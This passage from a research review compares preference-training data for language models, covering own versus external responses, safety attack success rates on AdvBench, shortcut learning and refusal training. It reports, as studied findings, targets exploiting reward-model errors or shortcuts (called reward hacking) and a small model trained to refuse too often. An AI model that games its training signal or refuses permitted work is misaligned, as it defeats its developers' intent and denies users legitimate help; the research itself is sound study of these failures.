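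The measure also picks up length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens and pairing a long response with a short one produces a large gap regardless of content. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters at the start, 1,278 after training on its own responses and 1,903 after training on the pool. Asked to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress", the SFT model answered "Red". After a round on the pool and another on its own responses, it listed ten kinds of dress, each with an example sentence, and offered more help. The experimenters picked this example because it is short, so it may not be typical. But part of what Zephyr learned from the pool may have been to write full answers instead of fragments, which it would learn quickly from pairs by two dissimilar writers. The length correction removes the judge's bias toward long answers, but it can't separate that bias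 from any real improvement that comes with a fuller answer.

### A much stronger external writer

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is only slightly larger than Zephyr, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has eight to ten times as many parameters as their main target models. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took five responses, either all from the target or all from Qwen, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. Both responses in each external pair therefore again came from the same model.

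One of their targets was Mistral 7B after SFT on dialogues, which is Zephyr's starting point under another name. Training it on Qwen's pairs gave a significantly higher length-controlled win rate than training it on its own. This seems at odds with the other experiment, in which pairs written by a single stronger model gave nearly the same kind of target no advantage. The two studies differ in at least three ways: Qwen is far stronger than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best and worst of five responses differ more than two random samples do, and the Qwen study used ArmoRM instead of PairRM. The stronger model's larger lead in quality may explain the different result, or the wider contrast within pairs may. Neither paper varied these separately.

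The order reversed for targets with more post-training. Wang, Li and colleagues tested these models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the target's answers with those of an early GPT-4. The Arena-Hard win rates reported here are not corrected for answer length.

| Target and benchmark | Start | Qwen2.5-72B's pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
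| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, Arena-Hard | 41.1 | 54.6 | 56.8 |

For Llama, the result is close to a tie. The gap is 1.2 points, while the sampling error on AlpacaEval 2 is up to 1.8 points for win rates near 50%. Llama's own responses had beaten the UltraFeedback pool by 6.3 points with the same target, but most of that lead disappeared against responses from a strong, recent model. The earlier lead may owe a good deal to the pool's age, since the pool dates from 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo judged Llama's responses to be better.

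Gemma-2-9B-it did better more consistently when trained on its own responses. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was higher than with Qwen's responses by 2.6 points on prompts from UltraFeedback, 3.7 on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and 0.3 on prompts from Infinity-Preference. The choice of external model made a bigger difference. Training on pairs written by Llama-3.3-70B gave 65.9%, about the same as Qwen's, but pairs by Athene-70B, another strong chat model of that size, gave only 57.2%. Testing only Athene would therefore have made external data look much worse than Gemma's own, although Qwen's was nearly as good.

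Wang, Li and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between quality and familiarity. ArmoRM gave Qwen's responses an average score of 0.151, against 0.147 for Gemma's and 0.144 for Llama's. To measure familiarity they used a consistency weight:

$$w = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the target gives token $v$ at that position, where $v$ ranges over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the target at that position. If the target gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, the denominator is 0.68, so the first word counts as 1.18 and the second as 0.29. A response made of the target's usual choices scores near 1. Llama's own responses scored 1.01 and Gemma's scored 0.91, while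 Qwen's responses scored 0.60 with Llama as the target and 0.54 with Gemma.

On this view, external responses win when their higher quality outweighs their unfamiliarity. Wang, Li and colleagues conjecture that unfamiliarity affects Mistral less because it has had little post-training. Athene's poor result shows that the size and reputation of the model writing the responses don't predict whether quality will outweigh unfamiliarity. The team proposes mixing the two sources within a response, which beat using either source alone on the two main targets.

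The comparison also included two small models. Gemma-2-2B-it scored 50.7% with Qwen's pairs and 50.4% with its own, a tie. SmolLM2-135M-Instruct scored 0.8% with Qwen's pairs and 1.0% with its own, too low to tell the sources apart.

### A smaller external writer

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) took their external responses from a model weaker than the target, EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model built for European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in English and again in six translations, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. For each prompt, the team paired the highest-scoring response (chosen) with the one whose score was nearest to two standard deviations below the average (rejected). They then repeated the procedure with responses by aya-3B, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, and trained EuroLLM-9B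 on those pairs.

They compared the two sources only on EuroEval, a collection of tests of knowledge, reading comprehension and word meaning, so the comparison measures accuracy more than helpfulness. The table shows how many points EuroLLM-9B's score changed when they trained it on each language separately.

| Language | Own pairs | aya-3B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.3 |
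| English | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Training on the model's own pairs raised scores by an average of 0.7 points across the seven languages, and training on aya-3B's pairs raised them by 0.1. The difference comes entirely from Italian; without it, both average gains are 0.2. The Danish result in favour of aya-3B's pairs is just as fragile, because it comes almost entirely from one test of word meaning, on which the score rose from 45 to 56. When the team trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with the model's own pairs and 0.2 with aya-3B's.

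Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the data's origin, not its quality. They argue that the effect appears whichever model supplies the external responses, but they tested only one. The reward model also gave that model's responses lower average scores than EuroLLM-9B's in every language. Origin and quality changed together, so the experiment can't show which one caused the gap.

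The two models also sampled their responses at different temperatures, 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B and 0.1 for aya-3B. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0.1, many of a model's 64 attempts at a prompt come out nearly alike, so the best and worst of them offer little to learn from. Training aya-3B on pairs built this way changed its own EuroEval scores by only −0.5 to +0.6 points. If such pairs do little for the model that wrote them, their small effect on EuroLLM-9B is weak evidence about whether the origin of the pairs matters.

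The clearer finding is that a weaker writer's pairs did little harm. DPO on aya-3B's pairs never lowered EuroLLM-9B's score by more than 0.7 points, whereas SFT on aya-3B's highest-scoring responses lowered it by 2.5 to 10.3 points, depending on the language and the training mix. This result and Zephyr's lack of any extra gain from a stronger writer's pairs both fit the idea that little of a writer's general level reaches the target when the same writer supplies both responses.

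Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling new responses during training, the approach Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024. With this method, EuroLLM-9B stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score on the Danish tests, while training on a fixed set of its own response pairs raised its score by about 0.6 points. The team suspects that EuroLLM-9B learned to exploit the reward model's errors. They had enough compute for only 16 responses per prompt in this version and tested one language, and they call the result suggestive.

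### Testing the two-stage explanation

The best evidence for two stages is that Zephyr gained 5.6 points from its own responses at first and 12.5 after a round on the pool. But points of win rate aren't equal steps of ability. Moving from 50% to 55% takes a smaller improvement than moving from 5% to 10%. The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic model, in which equal improvements multiply the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) by roughly equal factors. Converting the published win rates to odds gives these factors:

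| Starting point | Pool pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama after a pool round | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama after an own round | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Zephyr (SFT only) | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Zephyr after a pool round | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Zephyr after an own round | 1.8 | 1.5 |

On this scale, own pairs were about as useful to Zephyr before the pool round as after it, and about as useful to Llama as to Zephyr. The pool's value varied, falling from 3.0 to 1.2 presumably because the second pool round reused the same pairs, whereas own responses were new each time. The experimenters describe only one pool dataset. When Zephyr trained on the pool for the first time after a round on its own responses, the factor was still 1.8.

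A simpler account than two stages fits both models. Training on a model's own pairs helps by a similar amount in each round, while training on the pool helps a lot once, when the model has not yet learned what the pool can add. This account fits Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B less well. Training on their own responses lowered their scores in the first round by 1.6 and 0.6 points, from starting scores below 6%, as the two-stage theory would predict for models that seldom write good responses.

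It is also unclear what makes a target model ready to train on its own data. Of the five models, the one with the highest starting score is also the only one that had been through RLHF, so the effects of strength and earlier post-training can't be separated. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia has more than twice as many parameters as Phi-2 and both did better with the pool. Unfamiliarity with the external responses doesn't explain it either. The starting model gave its own response a higher probability than the pool's 91% of the time for Llama, 89% for Zephyr and 87% for Phi-2, so the pool was about equally unfamiliar to all three.

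Judge bias could have inflated some of the pool's gains. GPT-4 wrote some of the pool's responses, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may favour answers that resemble its own. That bias would help the pool with every target, so it might exaggerate Zephyr's gain but couldn't explain why Llama did better with its own responses. On the other hand, the comparison replaced the GPT-4 rankings that normally come with UltraFeedback with those of a much smaller model, which may have made the pool less useful than it is in practice.

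Results for the same trained model can also depend on the judge. On open-ended prompts, Zhang and colleagues compared aya-3B after training on its own pairs with the same model before that training. With a Qwen model as judge, the trained model's win rates ranged from 55.5% to 66.3% across seven languages. With Mistral's Magistral as judge, they ranged from 47.4% to 54.9% and were below 50% in Danish and English. The reward model that ranked the training pairs was also built on a Qwen model, so the Qwen judge may favour the same kinds of responses.

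How developers select preference pairs can matter more than which model writes the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 44.5% after two rounds of training on its own responses, with two samples per prompt and PairRM as judge. With five samples and ArmoRM, Wang, Li and colleagues reached 48.1% in one round using the model's own responses, and 46.9% using Qwen's. The training settings also differed, so better selection may not explain the whole gain.

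Scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 22.6% in Wang, Li and colleagues' evaluation, 24.6% in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* and 32.0% in Kim, Yun and colleagues' tests. This 9.4-point spread is as large as Llama's gain from its first round of training on its own responses.

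## Why can a stronger model's answers make the target less safe?

Training on a stronger model's answers can make the target less safe if those answers are always marked as chosen and the target's own as rejected. The target can then lower its loss by copying the stronger model's habits instead of learning which requests to refuse. Some labels may also be wrong, because no judge has compared the two answers. The main evidence comes from experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues. The share of test requests that received harmful answers was roughly 30 to 60 percentage points higher for models trained on such pairs than for the same models trained on their own ranked responses.

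### Seven training sets for each model

The experiment used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The experimenters first ran SFT on each model with 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people ranked responses from Alpaca models of three sizes. They then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and ran three passes of DPO on each set, with beta at 0.1.

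The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 AdvBench prompts, with simple averages over the six models. GPT-4o judged the answers, except in the last column, where an attack counts as successful if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list.

| Training pairs | Judge of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Mean of six | Mean of six, refusal phrases |
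|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses only | Reward model | 16 | 29 | 3 | 14 | 54 |
| Pool of 11 models | Reward model | 30 | 39 | 5 | 22 | 36 |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs | People | 27 | 41 | 25 | 26 | 74 |
| Pool of 6 models of similar size | Reward model | 26 | 40 | 17 | 28 | 63 |
| GPT-4o over own | None | 56 | 66 | 52 | 54 | 77 |
| Larger model over own | None | 50 | 68 | 62 | 55 | 85 |
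| Human-chosen over own | None | 64 | 68 | 56 | 57 | 86 |

With GPT-4o as judge, pairs of the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the three sets made without a judge gave the three highest rates. Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and report the same pattern.

They call the effect specific to safety because the choice of pairs barely changed average scores on general tests. They built these pairs from UltraFeedback prompts and averaged five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Across the training sets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58%, Mistral-7B-v0.3 averaged between 50% and 51%, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 63%. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Mistral scored 37% after training to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its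 own and 43% after training on pairs of its own answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it scored 50% with the GPT-4o pairs and 39% with its own, so the two differences nearly cancelled in the average.

The contrast between safety and general ability could also come partly from the different kinds of test used. The general benchmarks mostly have a model pick from given answers, so a change in how it writes may hardly affect its scores, whereas AdvBench has it write a full response.

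### The same chosen responses with different partners

Two rows of the table have the same chosen responses but different rejected ones. The rejected responses are external in the original SafeRLHF pairs, while those in the "human-chosen over own" pairs come from the target itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 27% with the external rejected responses and 64% with the target's own. All six models had a higher attack success rate with their own rejected responses, by 27 to 37 points.

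The harm was associated with the mismatch between the two responses in a pair. External origin can't explain this difference, since the chosen responses came from outside the target both times. The result is also an exception to Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the quality of the rejected one matters comparatively little.

Replacing the rejected response with the target's own answer also made the labels less reliable. The annotators had only judged the chosen response better than its original partner, and both could have been harmful. The target had already been trained on 50,000 safety examples in SFT and may have refused. If the chosen response was harmful and the target refused, the label is wrong, and DPO trains the target away from its refusal.

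Wrong labels seem less likely when GPT-4o writes the chosen responses, because it presumably refuses most harmful requests. Training on those pairs still gave rates between 30% and 66%. If GPT-4o and the target both refused, DPO would make GPT-4o's wording of the refusal more probable and the target's own wording less probable. Tajwar and colleagues found in smaller experiments that probability taken from a rejected response can move to responses outside the data. Some of those responses might comply with the request. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but Wang, Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected responses were refusals.

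The averages in the table differ more by whether a set had a judge than by who wrote its answers. All four sets with a judge average 28% or less, and all three without one average 54% or more. The pool of 11 models includes GPT-4o and four models much larger than the targets. It averages 22%, compared with 28% for the pool of six models of similar size, and four of the six targets did better with the larger pool. So stronger models' answers did no obvious harm when a judge could reject them.

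A cleaner test would keep GPT-4o and the target as the two writers and let a reward model pick the better answer. The paper lists this variant among its methods, but its table of results has no row for it, so the effect of mismatched style can't be separated from the effect of missing judgement. The reward model also contributes to the success of own pairs, because nothing else distinguishes the two responses. Comparing own pairs with the two pools is fairer, since all three used a reward model, and in that comparison own pairs lead by 8 to 14 points on average.

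### Signs of a shortcut

When the target was trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there. The loss remained fairly high and fell slowly when both responses in each pair came from the target. Wang, Chen and colleagues interpret the sudden drop as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective without achieving its purpose. With the loss that low, further updates to the model are tiny.

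The loss would also fall rapidly if the target quickly learned to refuse. Suppose GPT-4o refused every request and the target complied with every one. Refusal would then distinguish the chosen response in every pair, so the loss would fall rapidly and the target would become safer. The high attack success rates suggest that the target relied on some other difference between the responses.

To measure how easy the responses are to tell apart, the experimenters trained a linear classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected. Such a classifier represents a response $y$ as a list of numbers $h(y)$, multiplies each by a weight and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

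$$s(y) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(y) + b\big)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The classifier's loss is $-\log s(y)$ for a chosen response and $-\log(1 - s(y))$ for a rejected one. Guessing 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.69, while a score of 0.99 for a chosen response gives 0.01, so a low average loss means high separability. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the target wrote the rejected ones, the chosen scores clustered near 1 and the rejected scores near 0, with almost no overlap, whereas the scores overlapped widely when the target wrote both.

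Wang, Chen and colleagues then plotted each trained model's attack success rate against the classifier's loss on that model's training data. The success rate was high when the classifier could separate the responses very easily, lowest when separability was moderate, and somewhat higher again when the classifier could hardly separate them. The researchers suggest that very separable data lets the target rely on superficial patterns, and that barely separable data may contain too few differences relevant to safety or contradictory labels.

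The curve shows only a correlation. The data points differ in who wrote the responses and who judged them, as well as in separability, and the most separable sets include the ones that had no judge. The apparent harm from high separability could therefore come from the lack of a judge. A direct test would vary separability while keeping the writers, the judge and the quality of the responses the same. The optimum also depends on the classifier and the models used, so developers can't use it as a threshold for other data.

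### Three cues that did not explain the harm

The experimenters tried to find the pattern by removing possible cues from the "human-chosen over own" data. They report that the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B was 51% before these changes.

The experimenters tested whether length was the cause, because the target's responses to SafeRLHF prompts were much longer than the originals. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses lowered the rate only to 49%. They also removed leftover formatting from the target's responses, such as list symbols, speaker labels and markers for missing input, and the rate rose to 60%. GPT-4 then scored how closely each response addressed its prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the experimenters kept only pairs with equal scores, the rate was 53%.

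With 100 test prompts, none of these changes is large enough to distinguish from chance. Even the nine-point rise is only about 1.3 standard errors. But the gap they were meant to close is much larger, since the same model scored 22% after training on the original SafeRLHF pairs and 10% after training on its own.

The controls make it unlikely that length, format or relevance is the only cue, but each may still contribute. The experiment removed them one at a time, so if all three identify the writer, the target could still use the other two. The cue, or combination of cues, is still unknown.

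### How firm the safety figures are

Some of the gaps are far too large to be sampling error. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between own pairs (16%) and GPT-4o's responses over its own (56%) is more than six standard errors, while the difference between own pairs and the original SafeRLHF pairs (27%) is just under two. These calculations treat the results as independent, but all the models answered the same 100 prompts, so the true error of a difference is probably somewhat smaller.

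The models' own pairs beat the original SafeRLHF pairs in all six cases, by 11 points on average. They also beat the pool of 11 in all six, but for three models the gap was only two or three points. The paper gives one figure for each combination, without repeated training runs to show how much the result depends on chance. The agreement across all six models still strengthens the comparison with the pool.

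Counting refusal phrases changes the ranking at the top of the table. On this measure, the pool of 11 was safest or tied for safest with all six models, averaging 36% against 54% for own pairs. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, own pairs gave a rate of 68% by refusal phrases and 3% by GPT-4o's judgement. In the paper's sample answers, the model trained on the pool refuses with "Sorry, but I can't", while the model trained on own pairs calls the request inappropriate for the platform. A fixed list of phrases tends to miss less standard refusals, so GPT-4o's judgement is probably the better measure here.

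The three sets without a judge still do poorly on average when safety is measured by refusal phrases instead of GPT-4o's judgement, but not for every model. By refusal phrases, Llama-2-7B scored 64% when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own and 66% with its own pairs. Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 66% with GPT-4o's responses and 90% with the original SafeRLHF pairs. For both models, GPT-4o's judgement had ranked the two sets in the opposite order.

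Wang, Chen and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the cross-source pairs made the models less safe than they were after SFT or only failed to make them safer. The general scores come from models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't show whether the safest models had also started refusing harmless requests.

### Similar failures on general tests

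The closest independent test concerns general ability, not safety. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) examined a design used in part of Olmo 3's DPO data, in which two external models from the same family write the responses and the larger model's response is always labeled as preferred. They took their prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier small model from Olmo 3's developers. The original responses in that data came from many models and were ranked by a language model.

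All six of the study's main target models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, improved on average with the original data. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, half of the targets got worse, and the rest stayed the same or improved much less than with the original data. Other pairs of writers from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families did little better.

The experimenters also trained OLMo 2 1B itself, starting from its SFT version. The original data raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of writers lowered it by 0.1 on average. The difference was largest on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those on format or length. The original data raised that score by 7.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.3.

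These results weaken the claim that the problem is specific to safety. They also show that the harm can occur even when the rejected responses aren't the target's own, if one external writer always supplies the chosen responses and another always supplies the rejected ones.

Curci and colleagues worked out how well one feature of style predicts the label in such data. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen writer's responses that have the feature, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected writer's. Someone who sees only this feature would pick the response that has it, and toss a coin if both or neither do. If the two models write independently, the probability of picking the chosen response is

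$$\text{Acc} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. If the model that wrote the rejected responses uses headings more often, their absence becomes the cue, and $|p_c - p_r|$ replaces $p_c - p_r$. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because each model's habits stay the same.

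A feature that looks harmless across the whole dataset can still predict the label within each kind of prompt. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 90% of its mathematical answers and 10% of its conversational ones, and the smaller model uses them in 40% and 60%. With equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, both models use headings half the time, so headings predict nothing overall. But within each kind of prompt they predict the label 75% of the time, and a target can easily distinguish mathematics from conversation. Similarly, the length control in the safety experiment matched average lengths over the whole dataset, which could leave differences in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt.

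When a judge compares answers from a large pool of models, the model that uses more headings sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one. If the judge responds only to quality, and quality is unrelated to headings, chosen and rejected answers will have the same number of headings on average. But if better models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict which answer is chosen, however many models are in the pool.

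Measurements on the data fit this account. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. In the pairs written by OLMo models, the chosen responses were no longer than the rejected ones, yet training on them also gave poor results. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, of responses to school mathematics problems, without using their content. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one, was 83% on one OLMo pair and 100% on another pair picked as an extreme case. Chance is 50%.

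They did not remove these features and retrain, because the relevant features in a large mixed dataset differ between kinds of prompt and no one can list them all in advance. Instead, they had nine models write the responses, still without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. If writers' habits were the problem, this wider mix should have helped. It did for three of the four targets, though the gains were small. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B. It fell slightly for Mistral 7B, from 0.14 to 0.06.

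The results with nine writers remained well below those with the original data. The original data's advantage therefore can't come from the variety of writers alone, and the judge may account for much of the rest. The safety experiment supports this, since a pool labelled by a judge did far better than any set labelled by source.

### Correct labels do not prevent shortcuts

Wrong labels could explain part of the harm, but a model can also learn a shortcut when all the labels are right. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with a note reading "Reward: 5" beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without the note, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would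 not have revealed that they relied on it.

The cue's reliability mattered much more than its name. A nonsense word worked as well as "Reward". On a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B followed the misplaced note 5% of the time if the note had been right for half of the training questions, and 95% of the time if it had always been right. A cross-source dataset without a judge resembles the second case, since the model that wrote each answer perfectly predicts its label.

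In one experiment, the cue also interfered with learning the task. Jia and Wu turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. When tested without the note, models trained with a note that was right half the time solved 81% to 87% of the problems, while models trained with a note that was always right solved 32% to 41%. Accuracy stayed high on the common-sense questions, so a shortcut doesn't always replace the intended skill.

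DPO produced the same dependence, though less strongly. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs in which the correct letter was chosen and a wrong letter rejected. When the note marked a wrong option, that option received the highest score on 81% of questions with beta at 0.05 and on 62% with beta at 0.1, compared with 99% after SFT. These are scores for the next letter, not completed answers. The experiment is only an analogy for preference data, because the note was part of the prompt, whereas a writer's style is part of the response and the target has to produce it itself.

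Evidence that surface cues in real preference pairs impair judgements of safety comes from reward models. In *DynaCF* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3's human-ranked pairs. They made altered versions of each chosen response that kept its content but neutralised formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. If a small change of style greatly altered the margin between chosen and rejected, the reward model was relying on style for that pair. For pair $i$ they calculated the sensitivity

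$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|m_i - m_{i,k}\big| + \mu F_i, \qquad w_i = \max\big(0.1,\; 1 - s_i\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the original margin, $m_{i,k}$ is the margin with the $k$-th altered version, $K$ is the number of versions, $F_i$ is the share of versions that reverse the preference, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for reversals. The weight $w_i$ then multiplies the pair's loss, so pairs that depend heavily on style count for less.

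The weighting raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 80.5% to 88.7% on the safety part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response. An 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 90.2% to 91.3%. The sensitivities had to be recalculated during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them just once, before training, the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% without weighting. A fixed filter for suspicious pairs could therefore remove the wrong ones.

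The weighting might also help DPO, which uses the same Bradley-Terry comparison, but the experiment tested only reward models. The experiment is also relevant to the judge in the safety experiment, because a reward model that favours a certain style can pass that preference on to the target, even when the target wrote both responses.

Finding an unknown cue requires a wider search. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns and write each one as a small program that returns true or false for a given text. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, then edited a pattern out of each text while preserving the meaning and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed.

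The last step matters because models don't use every available cue. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns the search had found, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Classifiers of film reviews used none. Ravuru and Srivastava also found patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for testing reward models, but applied only the search and the statistical checks there. High separability in preference data is likewise a warning that a shortcut is available, but only an intervention can show that the target uses it.

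### Refusals from outside the target

External responses can also cause the opposite problem. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They first built its safety data by pairing human-written refusals, as the chosen responses, with the model's own responses, as the rejected ones. In a second version, they used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to make the model write the refusals itself.

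The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget earlier abilities, while its own refusals caused neither problem. Li and colleagues attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words of a text are to a model on average. The human wording had high perplexity, so training had to change the model a lot to make that wording likely. They report no figures for the comparison.

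Like the worst sets in the safety experiment, the first version pairs external chosen responses with rejected responses from the target. But the models in that experiment refused too rarely, not too often. The chosen responses may explain the difference. Bilibili's were all refusals, so a refusal reliably marked the chosen response. SafeRLHF's were only the better of two responses, and some may have complied. The attack success rate would not have revealed Bilibili's problem because it doesn't count needless refusals.

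For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the usual concern is that safety training weakens their reasoning, a loss sometimes called the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this loss in a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a ready-made set of refusals. Adding more of this data moved the model's answers to mathematics problems further from its original ones and lowered its accuracy. Rewriting a larger share of the data to suit the model reduced both effects.

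Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give a mathematical reason to prefer the model's own safe responses. Let $\pi$ be the model's current distribution over responses and $\pi(S)$ the probability that its response is safe. A target distribution $q$ that contains only safe responses must differ from $\pi$ by

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_S) + \log\frac{1}{\pi(S)}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\pi_S$ is the distribution of the model's responses after the unsafe ones are discarded. The last term is the same for every $q$. The first term is zero only if $q$ equals $\pi_S$, so training on the model's own filtered responses requires the smallest possible change. If the model answers safely 20% of the time, that minimum is 1.61, and a teacher that words its refusals differently increases the change required.

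A small change protects the model's other abilities but doesn't guarantee the best safety. Lee and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on a teacher's responses can restore safety, and object mainly that it weakens reasoning. Such fine-tuning uses no rejected responses, so the target can't reduce its loss merely by learning which model wrote each response. Their own method steers the model towards refusing, filters its responses with a separate safety model, and fine-tunes on those that remain. They report substantial safety gains with competitive reasoning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 models. Because of the steering, the responses no longer come exactly from $\pi_S$, and their advantage over a teacher's responses holds only while that distortion stays small.

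## What makes a rejected response useful to the target model?

The target model learns most from a rejected response when the model often writes such responses itself and when the response differs from the chosen one in a way that matters. These two properties are easy to confuse, since a pair can seem "easy to tell apart" either because the target would never write the rejected response or because that response is much worse than the chosen one.

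A rejected response is most useful when the target model is likely to write it and it differs clearly from the chosen response. Suppose the prompt asks why bread rises, and the chosen response says that yeast makes it rise. If the target often answers that flour swells in the heat, rejecting that answer corrects a mistake that users would see. Rejecting the equally wrong claim that the moon lifts the dough corrects nothing, because the target never makes that claim. The target might also write two correct yeast answers that differ in a single phrase. If one is chosen and the other rejected, the rejected answer is very likely, but the two are so similar that lowering its probability can also lower the probability of the chosen one.

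### Scripted failures and the target's own

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, trained language models in motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. The rejected responses were scripted failures at first, and the team later added the models' own failures. When a client argues against change, a counsellor can fail by confronting (arguing or lecturing) or by capitulating (dropping the goal to keep the client comfortable). The team took 298 such moments for training and 142 for testing from expert-annotated transcripts.

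At first, a strong model playing a flawed counsellor wrote the rejected responses. Training accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive implicit reward margin, rose to nearly 80%, but the target model, Qwen3-8B, hardly changed its replies. A judge compared its replies with the untrained model's on which better kept the session working toward its goal and which better respected the client's autonomy. After training with the strong model's scripted confrontational replies as the rejected responses, Qwen won 48% of the comparisons on the goal and 54% on autonomy, too close to 50% to count as a change. After the team added Qwen's own confrontational replies to the rejected responses, the win rates moved to 40% and 61%.

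Chen and colleagues argue that the scripted failures widened the margin only by making replies that Qwen already avoided even rarer. In their appendix, they also attribute the early figures to too small an update, since those runs made one pass through the data at half the later learning rate. The later runs made three passes, with beta at 0.5 instead of 0.1. Because the training settings changed along with the rejected responses, either could have produced the difference.

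The later runs offer a fairer comparison. Qwen3-8B confronted the client in 35% of its own sampled replies and capitulated in only 8.5%. With the same settings and about 500 pairs each, training against confrontation changed its replies, while training against capitulation left the win rates at 52% and 53%. The two failures differ in content as well as frequency, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of likelihood either. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, but they capitulated so rarely that the team had only 20 and 47 pairs to train with, too few to show much.

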